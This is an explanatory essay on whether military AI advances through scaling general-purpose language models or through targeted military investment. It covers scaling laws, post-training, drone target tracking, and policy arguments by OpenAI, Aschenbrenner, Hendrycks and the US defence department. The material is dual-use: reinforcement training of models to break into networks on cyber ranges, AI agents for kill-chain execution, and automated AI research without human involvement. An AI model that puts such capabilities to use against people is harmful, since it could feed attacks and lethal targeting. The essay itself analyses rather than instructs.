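# Does military AI advance by scaling large language models or by separate targeted investment?

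## What "scaling" and "targeted investment" mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out vehicles in drone video, attack and defend computer networks, draft plans and staff papers, and steer drones onto targets when the radio link fails. Some of this software is civilian. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and defence ministries buy access to them. Other software exists only because a ministry or contractor paid engineers to build it for a military job.

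General scaling means improving general-purpose models with more computing power, data and broad training, without aiming at a military task. Targeted investment means using money, data, training or engineering to produce a particular military capability. If general scaling drives military AI, armies get better systems largely by waiting for the next civilian model. If targeted investment drives it, armies get roughly the capabilities they pay for. The third main possibility is that each depends on the other and neither produces much progress alone. The answer may differ between tasks, such as hacking and finding tanks.

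### How developers make a large language model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with anywhere from millions to over a trillion adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build these models in stages, as described in the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

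Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. Developers collect up to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, have the network predict each token from the ones before it, and adjust its parameters to make the correct token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

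A freshly pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training, which covers all later training, shapes what it does. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a small set of worked examples of the behaviour they want. Van Duijn and colleagues say this takes minutes to hours, compared with months for pretraining a large commercial model, and note that fine-tuning often lets a smaller model beat a larger one on the specific task. Developers can also reward the answers that human raters prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the raters with a program. The model attempts a problem several times, the program checks each attempt, for example by testing whether code runs or a sum is correct, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The method depends on having such a program, which is easy to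 write for code but hard to imagine for judging whether a campaign plan is sound.

The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on a further 100 billion tokens of specialised data, under 2% as many, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). The later stages were meant to strengthen skills such as mathematics, code and reasoning, and post-training followed. So even a civilian model reflects choices about what it should be good at, and "general" is a matter of degree. Olmo 3 is also an open-weight model, meaning that the institute published its parameters and anyone can run and retrain it. The companies behind most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, keep the parameters private and sell access.

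Integration, the last step before use, connects a model to data, software, procedures and people. It includes writing a harness, the code that composes the model's prompts, runs tools for it and calls it repeatedly until the task is finished.

### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers judge pretraining by the loss. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and then they average. Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls smoothly as a power of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of the law:

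L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is the floor below which more compute cannot lower the loss, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to measurements. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found a small α, about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

For a worked example it helps to separate the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D. Compute is roughly proportional to the two multiplied together. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted a well-known law of this kind and obtained:

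L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Putting in three sizes of model gives these values:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative compute | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.53 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.96 | 14% |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40, and the next lowers it by only 0.18. The bottom row is an extrapolation, since the largest models used to fit the original law had little more than 16 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats such laws as local empirical models whose slopes differ between regimes, and warns against reading them as universal theorems.

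Scaling does not have to mean a bigger model. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into parameters, but Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, was trained with the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and beat it on a large range of tests.

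Scaling can be expected to improve a model broadly because the loss is an average over everything in the text, including recipes, court judgments and Python, and the surest way to lower it is to predict many of those things better. Some of the gain also extends to material unlike the training data. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on other collections, including books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in step with the loss on text like the training data. A gain on one task that comes from training on others is called transfer, and the argument that general scaling drives military AI depends heavily on it. But Wikipedia is fairly similar to the web pages those models were trained on, so the constant gap is weak evidence about transfer to radar tracks or operation orders.

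It is harder to predict which skills will appear, and when, than to predict average performance. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the problem to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a given day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly. The paper's clearest example is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

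Part of a jump like this can come from the scoring. Suppose an answer counts only if all three digits are correct. Accuracies of 20%, 43% and 93% on single digits would then yield scores of about 1%, 8% and 80%, a more sudden rise than in the single-digit accuracy. But changing the scoring does not remove every irregularity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or jumped. Compute alone also predicts performance on particular tasks poorly. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained with the same compute scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning.

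A defence planner can therefore expect with some confidence that a much larger training run will produce a model that is better at most things, but can't use the scaling law to predict when a model will be able to do a particular task, such as planning an air-refuelling schedule.

### Purpose-built systems

Engineers make a purpose-built system for one kind of task. To build an object detector, people draw a box around each vehicle in a large set of images and label it. Engineers then train a network to reproduce the boxes and labels, and test it on images it has not seen. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes an even simpler system, a classifier that can only label an image as "jeep", "truck", "tank", another vehicle from a fixed list, or none of these.

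How well such a system works depends on how closely its training images match what the camera records. The US Department of Defense began applying detectors to drone video in 2017 through Project Maven. In 2022, the project had to gather new imagery and retrain its algorithms because they were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, 2026).

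A network this narrow can be small enough for edge computing, meaning it runs on the device itself instead of in a data centre. Grossman and Goldman give the example of "pixel-lock" software on Ukrainian drones. The operator marks a patch of the video image as the target and hands over control before the drone flies into Russian jamming. The model then scores every patch of each new frame for the likelihood that it shows the same object, and the drone steers towards the best match. Better cameras, better onboard chips and more footage might improve how well this works, but a scaling law for text has no direct bearing on it.

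### Five places where effort can go

Between raw data and a system in the field, money and labour can enter at five points.

| Where the effort goes | What it buys | How it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Larger models, more text, more chips | General scaling |
| General post-training | Skill at following instructions, reasoning, coding and using tools | General scaling |
| Post-training on a military or cyber task | Practice at, for example, finding and exploiting software flaws | Disputed |
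| Integration | Links to military data, software, procedures and people | Targeted investment |
| Purpose-built models and their hardware | Labelled imagery, detectors, sensors, onboard chips | Targeted investment |

General post-training belongs with scaling, even though the classic scaling laws leave it out, because equating scaling with ever larger pretraining runs is a few years out of date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift performance on tasks substantially with no change in pretraining compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

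Most of the argument over cyber capability concerns the disputed row. For example, a company might give a pretrained model thousands of exercises on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence, and reward each successful break-in. This looks like targeted investment, because somebody chose the skill, built the range and paid for the computing time, and without the exercises the model would presumably be worse at hacking. But it could also be called ordinary scaling. Developers use the same reward method for mathematics and code, the exercises would teach a weak pretrained model very little, and the company may be paying for them to improve a product that it sells mainly to civilians. Breaking software also takes much the same knowledge as writing it, so training on ordinary programming may make a model better at hacking even if nobody intended it.

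Most cases can be classified by the purpose of the training. Training is targeted if a developer chooses it to produce a cyber or military skill, whoever pays for it. Hacking ability that arises as a by-product of general programming practice is called transfer and counts as general scaling. Outsiders have trouble telling which happened because commercial developers seldom publish their full training procedure, so the purpose has to be inferred from the results.

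The third row is emptier outside computer networks. Grossman and Goldman say coding models are strong because there is a lot of code online and it is relatively easy to check whether an answer is right, and they call the shortage of good data in warfighting "a fundamental limitation". This is partly why they think a force does not need the most advanced model. In their view, it gains more from understanding its data and getting a good enough model into an operational system. They write that projects fail because the data are poor, because the model never leaves the laboratory, or because nobody fits it properly into existing systems. This is a practitioners' argument, and they do not measure how much each of these problems matters. Integration still gets its own row because connecting a model to an army's data may decide whether the army gains anything, even though it changes none of the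 model's parameters.

### Three tests

Nobody can rerun the past decade with one source of progress switched off. Three questions get part of the way there.

*Would the capability still improve if frontier models stopped improving?* Evidence that it would is a fixed or old model doing better on a military task after someone adds data, fine-tuning or a better harness. A detector that improves with each new batch of labelled images clearly meets this test.

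One test of whether a military capability comes from scaling is whether it would still improve if military spending stayed flat. The best evidence comes from new civilian models that outperform their predecessors on a military task before any defence ministry has adapted them. However, the developer may have trained the model for that task itself, in which case a freeze on defence budgets would leave much of the targeted effort in place. For cyber, the test therefore has to assume that companies' own cyber training is frozen too.

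Together, the two answers point to one of the positions set out at the start. If a capability rises only while frontier models improve, it is a product of general scaling. If it rises only with military money, it is a product of targeted investment. If either freeze would stop it, scaling and targeted investment depend on each other. If neither freeze would stop it, armies have two independent routes to the same result.

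*Do models of equal general ability differ on the military task?* If only general ability mattered, two models that score equally on broad tests should also score equally on the military one. A gap between them suggests that training on the task, or at least a different mix of data, made the difference. Research models allow a clean version of this comparison. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their size and architecture differ. If two such models later differed on a military task, the first causes to check would be post-training and integration.

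Frontier models do not come in such matched pairs, because their developers use different and mostly undisclosed data. That leaves benchmark scores as the measure of general ability, and the choice of measure can determine the result of a comparison. In their 2025 study of 46 tasks, Lourie and colleagues also compared two pretraining collections by how fast models improved on a question-answering test as their loss fell. Measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which collection looked better.

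Release dates also make the effect of scale hard to isolate. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites work showing that post-training on the tested tasks makes performance look more predictable than it otherwise would and confounds the effects of time and scale. Newer models tend to have used more compute and had more training on the tested tasks, so one would expect hacking scores to rise with compute whichever of the two caused the improvement.

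The answer affects policy. If general scaling drives a capability, a defence ministry should spend on fast access to each new civilian model. Export controls on advanced chips would then hold back a rival's army along with its companies, since pretraining is particularly sensitive to policies on access to computing power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A halt to frontier development would also slow military AI. Fine-tuning takes far fewer resources than pretraining, and small detectors can run on a drone. Where a capability depends mainly on these, chip controls have less effect, a halt would leave many weapons programmes running, and the budget should go to labelled data, test ranges and integration teams. If scaling and targeted investment depend on each other, cutting off frontier models would still slow military AI, but perhaps only after some years, because armies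 would have the existing models left to exploit.

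## The case that general scaling drives military AI

Some people expect general-purpose models to change armed forces more than any system built for military use. OpenAI published a careful version of this view in February 2026, in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers only frontier systems that can plan, reason and coordinate, and excludes "narrow applications like image recognition or late-phase targeting". Pruet and colleagues accept that specialised models are already changing warfare, but they think more general models "may have the greatest potential for transforming the security landscape". They also think the boundary between the two is blurring "as specialized functions yield to more general systems".

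Aschenbrenner (2024) went further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly calls it "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has adopted part of this view as policy. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) describes military AI as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation".

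Put together, their argument has five steps:

1. War is largely cognitive work.
2. General models do more of that work with each generation.
3. General systems take over functions that used to need specialised ones.
4. AI that speeds up research speeds up weapons research too.
5. So the country that leads in general AI will lead militarily.

### War as cognitive work

Pruet and colleagues expect AI to affect states mainly through a few general functions: scientific research, awareness of the situation, planning, forecasting and the efficient use of resources. All of these are mental work, and armed forces employ a great many people to do it. The Department of Defense strategy aims to put commercial models directly in the hands of three million civilian and military personnel, through a service called GenAI.mil. It also calls for AI agents, models that carry out tasks of many steps on their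 own, to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.)

Pruet and colleagues also argue that a modest lead in thinking could matter a great deal. They define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably work out the consequences, given noisy information and limited time and computing power. Some operations contain traps, moves that look attractive at first and turn out badly only later. Suppose a change of supply route looks good for seven decisions and fails at the eighth. A headquarters that can see seven decisions ahead will take the route, while one that can see eight will avoid it and can set similar traps for the first. A slightly longer planning horizon can therefore produce a jump in military results, even if the model itself improved smoothly.

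This is a good reason not to infer military value directly from a scaling curve, but the argument is theoretical, with no measured planning horizon for any model or staff. It also works best where both sides know the situation fairly well, as in chess. If a staff doesn't know where the enemy's reserves are, looking another move ahead may add very little.

People who hold this view also concede that thinking is only part of war. Hendrycks and colleagues write that even if a superintelligence supplied the plans for a comprehensive missile defence, how fast a country could build it might still depend on its existing industrial capacity. One of their near-term priorities is a secure supply of drones, because many states rely on Chinese manufacturers for key parts. "Largely cognitive" is therefore a plausible description of the work of a headquarters, an intelligence agency or a cyber unit, but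 a much less plausible one for an army that has run out of shells.

### What general models can learn to do

Pruet and colleagues draw two lessons from recent history to support the claim that general models will do ever more of this work. The first is that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, will solve any challenge for which success can be measured, given enough computing power and data. They base this on results between 2012 and 2016, when such networks recognised images, played Atari games and beat the best human players at Go. The second, drawn from the years since, is that a great many problems that people solve by thinking can be put into a form that suits deep learning.

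They add that mathematics, coding, writing and other skills have tended to improve together. If that continues, the developer that first reaches one threshold will be the first to reach many. The whole case depends on this transfer, because a general lead would then carry over to military tasks that nobody had trained models for.

The argument's weak point is that it requires a way to measure success, which is far harder for a campaign plan than for code. The authors acknowledge that progress so far has been greatest on problems with clear right and wrong answers, and they expect better evaluations and synthetic data to extend it to other problems. But someone has to build those evaluations. If a defence ministry pays for a simulator that scores campaign plans, and a developer trains a model on it, the resulting skill comes from targeted investment as well as scaling.

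It is also unclear why skills have risen together. They may share an underlying ability, or the same few companies may have worked on all of them at once. Pruet and colleagues themselves describe a possible "spiky AI" with extraordinary ability in narrow areas, such as cyber security. If military skills are spiky, a lead in mathematics would be weak evidence of a lead in logistics.

### Whether general systems absorb specialised ones

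General models have already absorbed some tasks that once required specialized systems. AlphaGo, which Pruet and colleagues treat as the culmination of narrow systems, could only play Go. A single model can now converse, write software, translate between languages and solve some advanced mathematics problems. An army that wants intercepted messages translated has much less reason than it once had to commission its own translation system.

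However, the paper names no military function in which general models have displaced specialised systems. It excludes image recognition and late-phase targeting, so it never compares a general model with a purpose-built one on the tasks where purpose-built systems are best established. The trend it claims, of specialised functions yielding to general models, could hold for translation without holding for a drone that has to follow a truck with the radio link jammed.

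A better defense of the claim is that a general model can improve a drone without flying it. The model could write the tracking software, label the footage or design the next small network for engineers to load onto the drone's own chip. The drone would still run a purpose-built system, but that system's rate of improvement would come to depend on general models. This fits the authors' expectation that AI's most significant effects on security will be indirect. It also makes the claim harder to test, because a better tracker would look like a success for targeted investment even if a general model had done most of the engineering.

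Computing power has also helped purpose-built systems more directly. Pruet and colleagues quote the University of Toronto team whose eight-layer network set a new standard in image recognition in 2012. The team thought its results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are the chips used for training). An army can wait for faster chips, but it can't expect anyone else to collect the imagery it needs, as Project Maven found when its detectors had to work in Ukrainian snow.

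### Faster weapons research

This case depends mostly on AI's effect on research. If general AI speeds up science and engineering, it should also speed up military science and engineering, including work on weapons that will never run a language model.

Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, by 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, without anyone building an AI specifically to hunt submarines. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. Before the last one first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that boat's life.

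One possible route is through superconductors, which can make extremely sensitive detectors of the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. Existing superconductors have to be kept very cold. A material that worked at higher temperatures would make the detectors easier to use at sea, and generative AI is beginning to show promise in the search for such materials. According to the paper, nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

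A second route is for general models to rediscover secrets. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before outsiders described it publicly. Such secrets are mathematics or physics, so a sufficiently capable model could work them out again without spying.

The scale of civilian spending also supports the case. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that US private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and say that the largest American data-centre companies were spending several times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Department of Defense's 2025 budget for research, development, testing and evaluation was about $140 billion. Governments would therefore get a tool for faster research from a civilian effort comparable in size to their own defence research. However, these figures do not measure the tool's value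 to a weapons laboratory, and some of the civilian money pays for running chatbots.

How much could faster thinking speed up a weapons programme? Let *s* be the share of a project's time that goes on work AI can do, and *k* the factor by which AI speeds up that work. If nothing else changes, the whole project goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If analysis and design take half of a project's time and AI does them a hundred times faster, the project finishes only about twice as fast. If they take nine-tenths of the time, it finishes about nine times as fast. The tenfold speed-up in the submarine example therefore requires AI to take over more than nine-tenths of the work, or to shorten the building and sea trials as well. AI may be able to take over close to that share of the work in codebreaking and software, but surely not in building warships.

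Aschenbrenner's answer is that AI will solve robotics. Robot factories would then build more robot factories, and physical work would speed up along with the thinking. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers producing a century of military advances in less than a decade. Hendrycks and colleagues are more restrained about a related process, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They picture 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, which is roughly the labour of a million people. Yet they think even a tenfold overall speed-up would be alarming, since it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. That speed-up is far smaller than the added labour alone would suggest, even though the research is done almost entirely on computers.

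There is little evidence for any particular figure. Pruet and colleagues think the case that AI will substantially advance science is getting stronger, but report "very few measurements of its impact and no sound ability to project" it. They cite the ambition of Microsoft's chief executive to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also cite the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that researchers may keep flawed theories for longer if AI lets them make better predictions with those theories.

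Faster research is therefore a strong argument that general AI could come to drive progress in weapons, but a weaker argument that it could do so alone. A navy needs a sensing programme before AI can speed it up tenfold, and it still has to pay for the prototypes.

### From a lead in AI to a military lead

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in. The US-led coalition, which he says had a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence brings ten years of military progress in one year, a lead of two or three years in AI would create a technological gap as large as the one between the coalition and Iraq.

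The calculation is right if its premise is true, but the coalition's advantage came from equipment it had already built and learned to use. A country two years ahead in AI might have twenty years' worth of design improvements but still be using its existing tanks.

An older, economic version of the argument avoids this difficulty. In *AI Race*, a guest article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch point to the Second World War. Germany and Japan began with an edge in operations and technology, but American civilian industry, including the car factories, gave the Allies far more tanks and aircraft. If AI makes one economy grow much faster than another, the richer country can outproduce its rival even if none of its models suit a battlefield. This version doesn't require superintelligence, but it requires a large effect on growth and enough time for that effect to accumulate.

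Pruet and colleagues also appeal to history, citing the marine chronometer, which let ships determine longitude precisely, and the electric telegraph as general advances that changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. The chronometer is an awkward example for them because it was generally useful but also had targeted public money behind it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, and the clockmaker John Harrison spent decades pursuing that prize.

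A lead also has to last and reach the troops. Aschenbrenner thinks China could steal the key algorithms or the finished models from poorly guarded American laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatens to dominate them, for instance by cyberattack or strikes on its data centres, and they base the deterrence part of their strategy on this. They also note that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used it better in the Second. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told OpenAI that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process", an objection that supports the case for targeted investment.

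### Present models or future ones

The four main statements of the view do not concern the same technology.

| Holder | The AI that the main claim concerns | Position on AI at the time of writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence | Makes no claim that existing models give a decisive advantage |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Superintelligence | Armed forces should secure drones and bring AI into command and cyber offence |
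| Pruet and colleagues | Frontier models, with no dates or end point | AI has not yet changed the foundations of national power |
| Department of Defense | The newest commercial models | Forces should have each one within 30 days of its public release |

Pruet and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of a large effect so far. The models may not be capable enough, in which case more scaling is the remedy. Or people may not have found the right way to use them yet, as when factory owners first used electricity as a direct substitute for centralised mechanical power. In that case, better models could arrive for years without doing armies much good.

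Only the Department of Defense relies heavily on models it can already buy. Its strategy is one of three AI memoranda dated 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. The strategy says the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and makes delivery within 30 days a primary criterion in buying models. The department also plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in AI. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the US National Defense University, mentions plans to integrate commercial models such as xAI's Grok across classified and unclassified networks.

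The 30-day rule is a bet on general scaling, since it would be pointless if each new release were no better than the last. But the strategy gives no evidence that newer models make a force more effective. It orders officials to create measures of use and "mission impact", so in January 2026 the department was still planning how to find out whether they do.

The strategy also relies on more than scaling. It lists operational data from two decades of combat among America's main advantages, but calls that data meaningless if developers and operators cannot exploit it. Its seven leading projects include targeted investments such as Swarm Forge, which tests new ways of fighting with AI; Ender's Foundry, which builds simulations; and Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said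 that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential", as reported in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He was describing a deployment problem, which a better model would not solve.

Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, has since put more stress on existing technology. In August 2025, five months after the strategy appeared, he and Selina Xu wrote that the arrival of human-level general AI was uncertain, and worried that Silicon Valley was "bypassing crucial opportunities to use the technology that already exists" (quoted by the blog New Savanna, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says its own research supports their point that a singular focus on large language models distracts American companies from practical applications. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the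 Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and whom OpenAI's authors interviewed, has made a similar criticism.

So the strong conclusion, that leadership in general AI brings military dominance, applies to systems far more capable than those its proponents were writing about. For present models, the case supports the more modest conclusion that each release can improve the parts of military work that consist of text, code and analysis. A large effect is most likely in cyber operations.

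### The interests of those who make the case

Several of these authors stand to gain if governments believe them. OpenAI sells frontier models. Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, when he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, he told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts this and argues that the idea of a race with China serves the companies that promote it. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for general AI alongside his essays.

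Their defenders can point out that people with no model to sell take the same possibility seriously. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University article, predicts human-level general AI within a decade and argues that the military profession should prepare for it. The Department of Defense buys AI and would waste its own money if it were wrong. OpenAI also makes points that a salesman would leave out. In its paper, it acknowledges that AI has not yet changed the foundations of national power, and it quotes Danzig's remark. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise oppose a state-led crash programme to build superintelligence, and Fortune (2025) reported their warning that treating AI like the Manhattan Project could backfire.

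This is reason enough not to dismiss the argument because of who makes it, but it doesn't make the forecasts independent evidence. A buyer's policy shows what the buyer believes, and OpenAI's authors chose the quotations from outside experts in their paper. The best check is the forecasters' record. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard from May 2026, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's dated predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. That lends some credibility to Aschenbrenner's views on the growth of AI. His military prediction has no score yet because it begins with superintelligence.

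## The case that targeted investment drives military AI

The case for targeted investment starts from the AI that armed forces already use. Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer, finds that American systems are mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. His report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, appeared in August 2026, when some of those systems already included frontier models. He accepts that AI greatly sped up American air strikes on Iran, but says this neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights.

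People who think targeted investment drives military AI can point out that models learn from data, and data about war are scarce, secret and full of enemy deception. Weapons also need hardware, testing and doctrine (the agreed methods by which a force fights). Training a chatbot on public text supplies none of these, so on this view military capability comes from deliberate spending.

### Data from war

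Self-driving cars show how much data a machine may need before it can act in a messy physical setting. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, has over 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, yet it still relies on remote staff to guide cars through difficult situations. As Steckler notes, no comparable dataset exists for autonomous systems in unfamiliar military settings. Uncrewed ships are also worse than people at spotting whales because developers have too few examples to train on.

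Armed forces also make poor use of the data they have. In 2024, the manager of Project Linchpin, a US Army programme for supplying AI, said the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. A Navy official said warships' sensors produce far more data than the Navy captures.

Secrecy makes the shortage worse. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) quotes Craig Martell of the US Department of Defense's digital and AI office warning that typing information into a public AI tool is like releasing it publicly. A ministry that wants a model to learn from classified records therefore has to arrange separate, secure training.

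The enemy also tries to make the data misleading. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable decoys and fake bunkers, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data. Waymo doesn't face this problem because other drivers aren't trying to deceive its cars.

This argument is strong for cameras, radar and other sensors, but weaker for staff work, because officers write in ordinary language. Civilian methods can also transfer to military use even when civilian data do not. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) points out that tagging holiday photos and tagging Project Maven's drone video are the same task. The Department of Defense could therefore use existing image recognition methods, though it had to pay for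 labelled drone footage.

### Eight barriers to adoption

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight classes. He draws on his own service and on interviews with American officials, engineers and people with experience of the war in Ukraine, and uses autonomous drones as his main case.

| Barrier | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical problems | Research that has to succeed before large-scale use is feasible | The best object detectors for small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions |
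| Cultural inertia | Resistance from people and units | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with unsuitable Shadow drones until 2025 |
| Bureaucratic processes | Rules and procedures for buying and managing equipment | An Army study of reforms to weapons buying between 1960 and 2009 found only minor improvements |
| Political obstacles | Resistance from politicians, companies, campaigners or voters | Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones |
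| Industrial challenges | Factories, workers and funding | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals |
| Testing and evaluation | Proof that a system is safe and reliable | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew about a year after its 2012 contract but could not begin operations until 2019 |
| Integration complexities | Fitting a system into units and training people to trust it | In 2024, a warship captain fighting Houthi forces put off an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat |
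| Oversight constraints | Human decisions that slow a mission | Pilots report waiting up to an hour for permission to fire in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

Steckler's "integration complexities" cover only part of integration, which also includes data, software and much of the procedure in the other rows.

Only the first barrier is mainly about how well the AI works. A much better model would leave most of the others in place. The civilian AI boom may make one of them worse, because companies that build uncrewed ships now compete with data-centre builders for engines from the same manufacturers, including Caterpillar.

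But spending on a military task can also fail to produce a capability. In Iraq in 2006, the Army teamed drones with Apache helicopters, and the commander of the aviation brigade involved said this raised the rate of successful missions from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, a drone it already owned. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could handle, so units began leaving it behind when they went to war. The Army spent hundreds of millions of dollars before giving up. Steckler, who served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to the idea, blames a culture in which officers earned promotion by reporting success. So the argument should be only that deliberate effort is necessary, not that spending is enough to produce a capability.

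Ukraine provides better evidence that effort can work. Before 2022, it usually took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system there, and Ukraine has since cut this to as little as two weeks. This required cheap drones, an invasion and officials willing to accept failures, but not a better model. Steckler expects that a total war with China would similarly remove many American political and bureaucratic obstacles, although it would not immediately produce missing components.

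Steckler himself says that drones are among the hardest cases for military AI. Software-only tools are simpler to build and spread, and AI is already common in intelligence analysis and strategic planning. His eight barriers therefore apply much less to a model that summarises reports than to one that flies a drone.

### Do narrow models do the work?

People often confuse the claim that narrow, purpose-built models do the military work with the claim that integration is the bottleneck, so armies gain from AI only as fast as they can put it to use. If an army spent five years fitting a frontier model into its command system and then relied on it every day, that would support the claim about integration but count against the claim about narrow models.

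Khlaaf and colleagues argue that narrow models built for specific military purposes are "more effective at a given task" and that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. In their view, this is why AI companies are working with armed forces to fine-tune commercial models on military data.

Their evidence for the first point is thin. They cite two works, one of them a magazine article about small language models from Apple and Microsoft, and make no comparison of their own. The worst failures they describe also came from narrower systems. They say error-prone predictions from three Israeli targeting systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza, and they acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model (their term for a general-purpose model).

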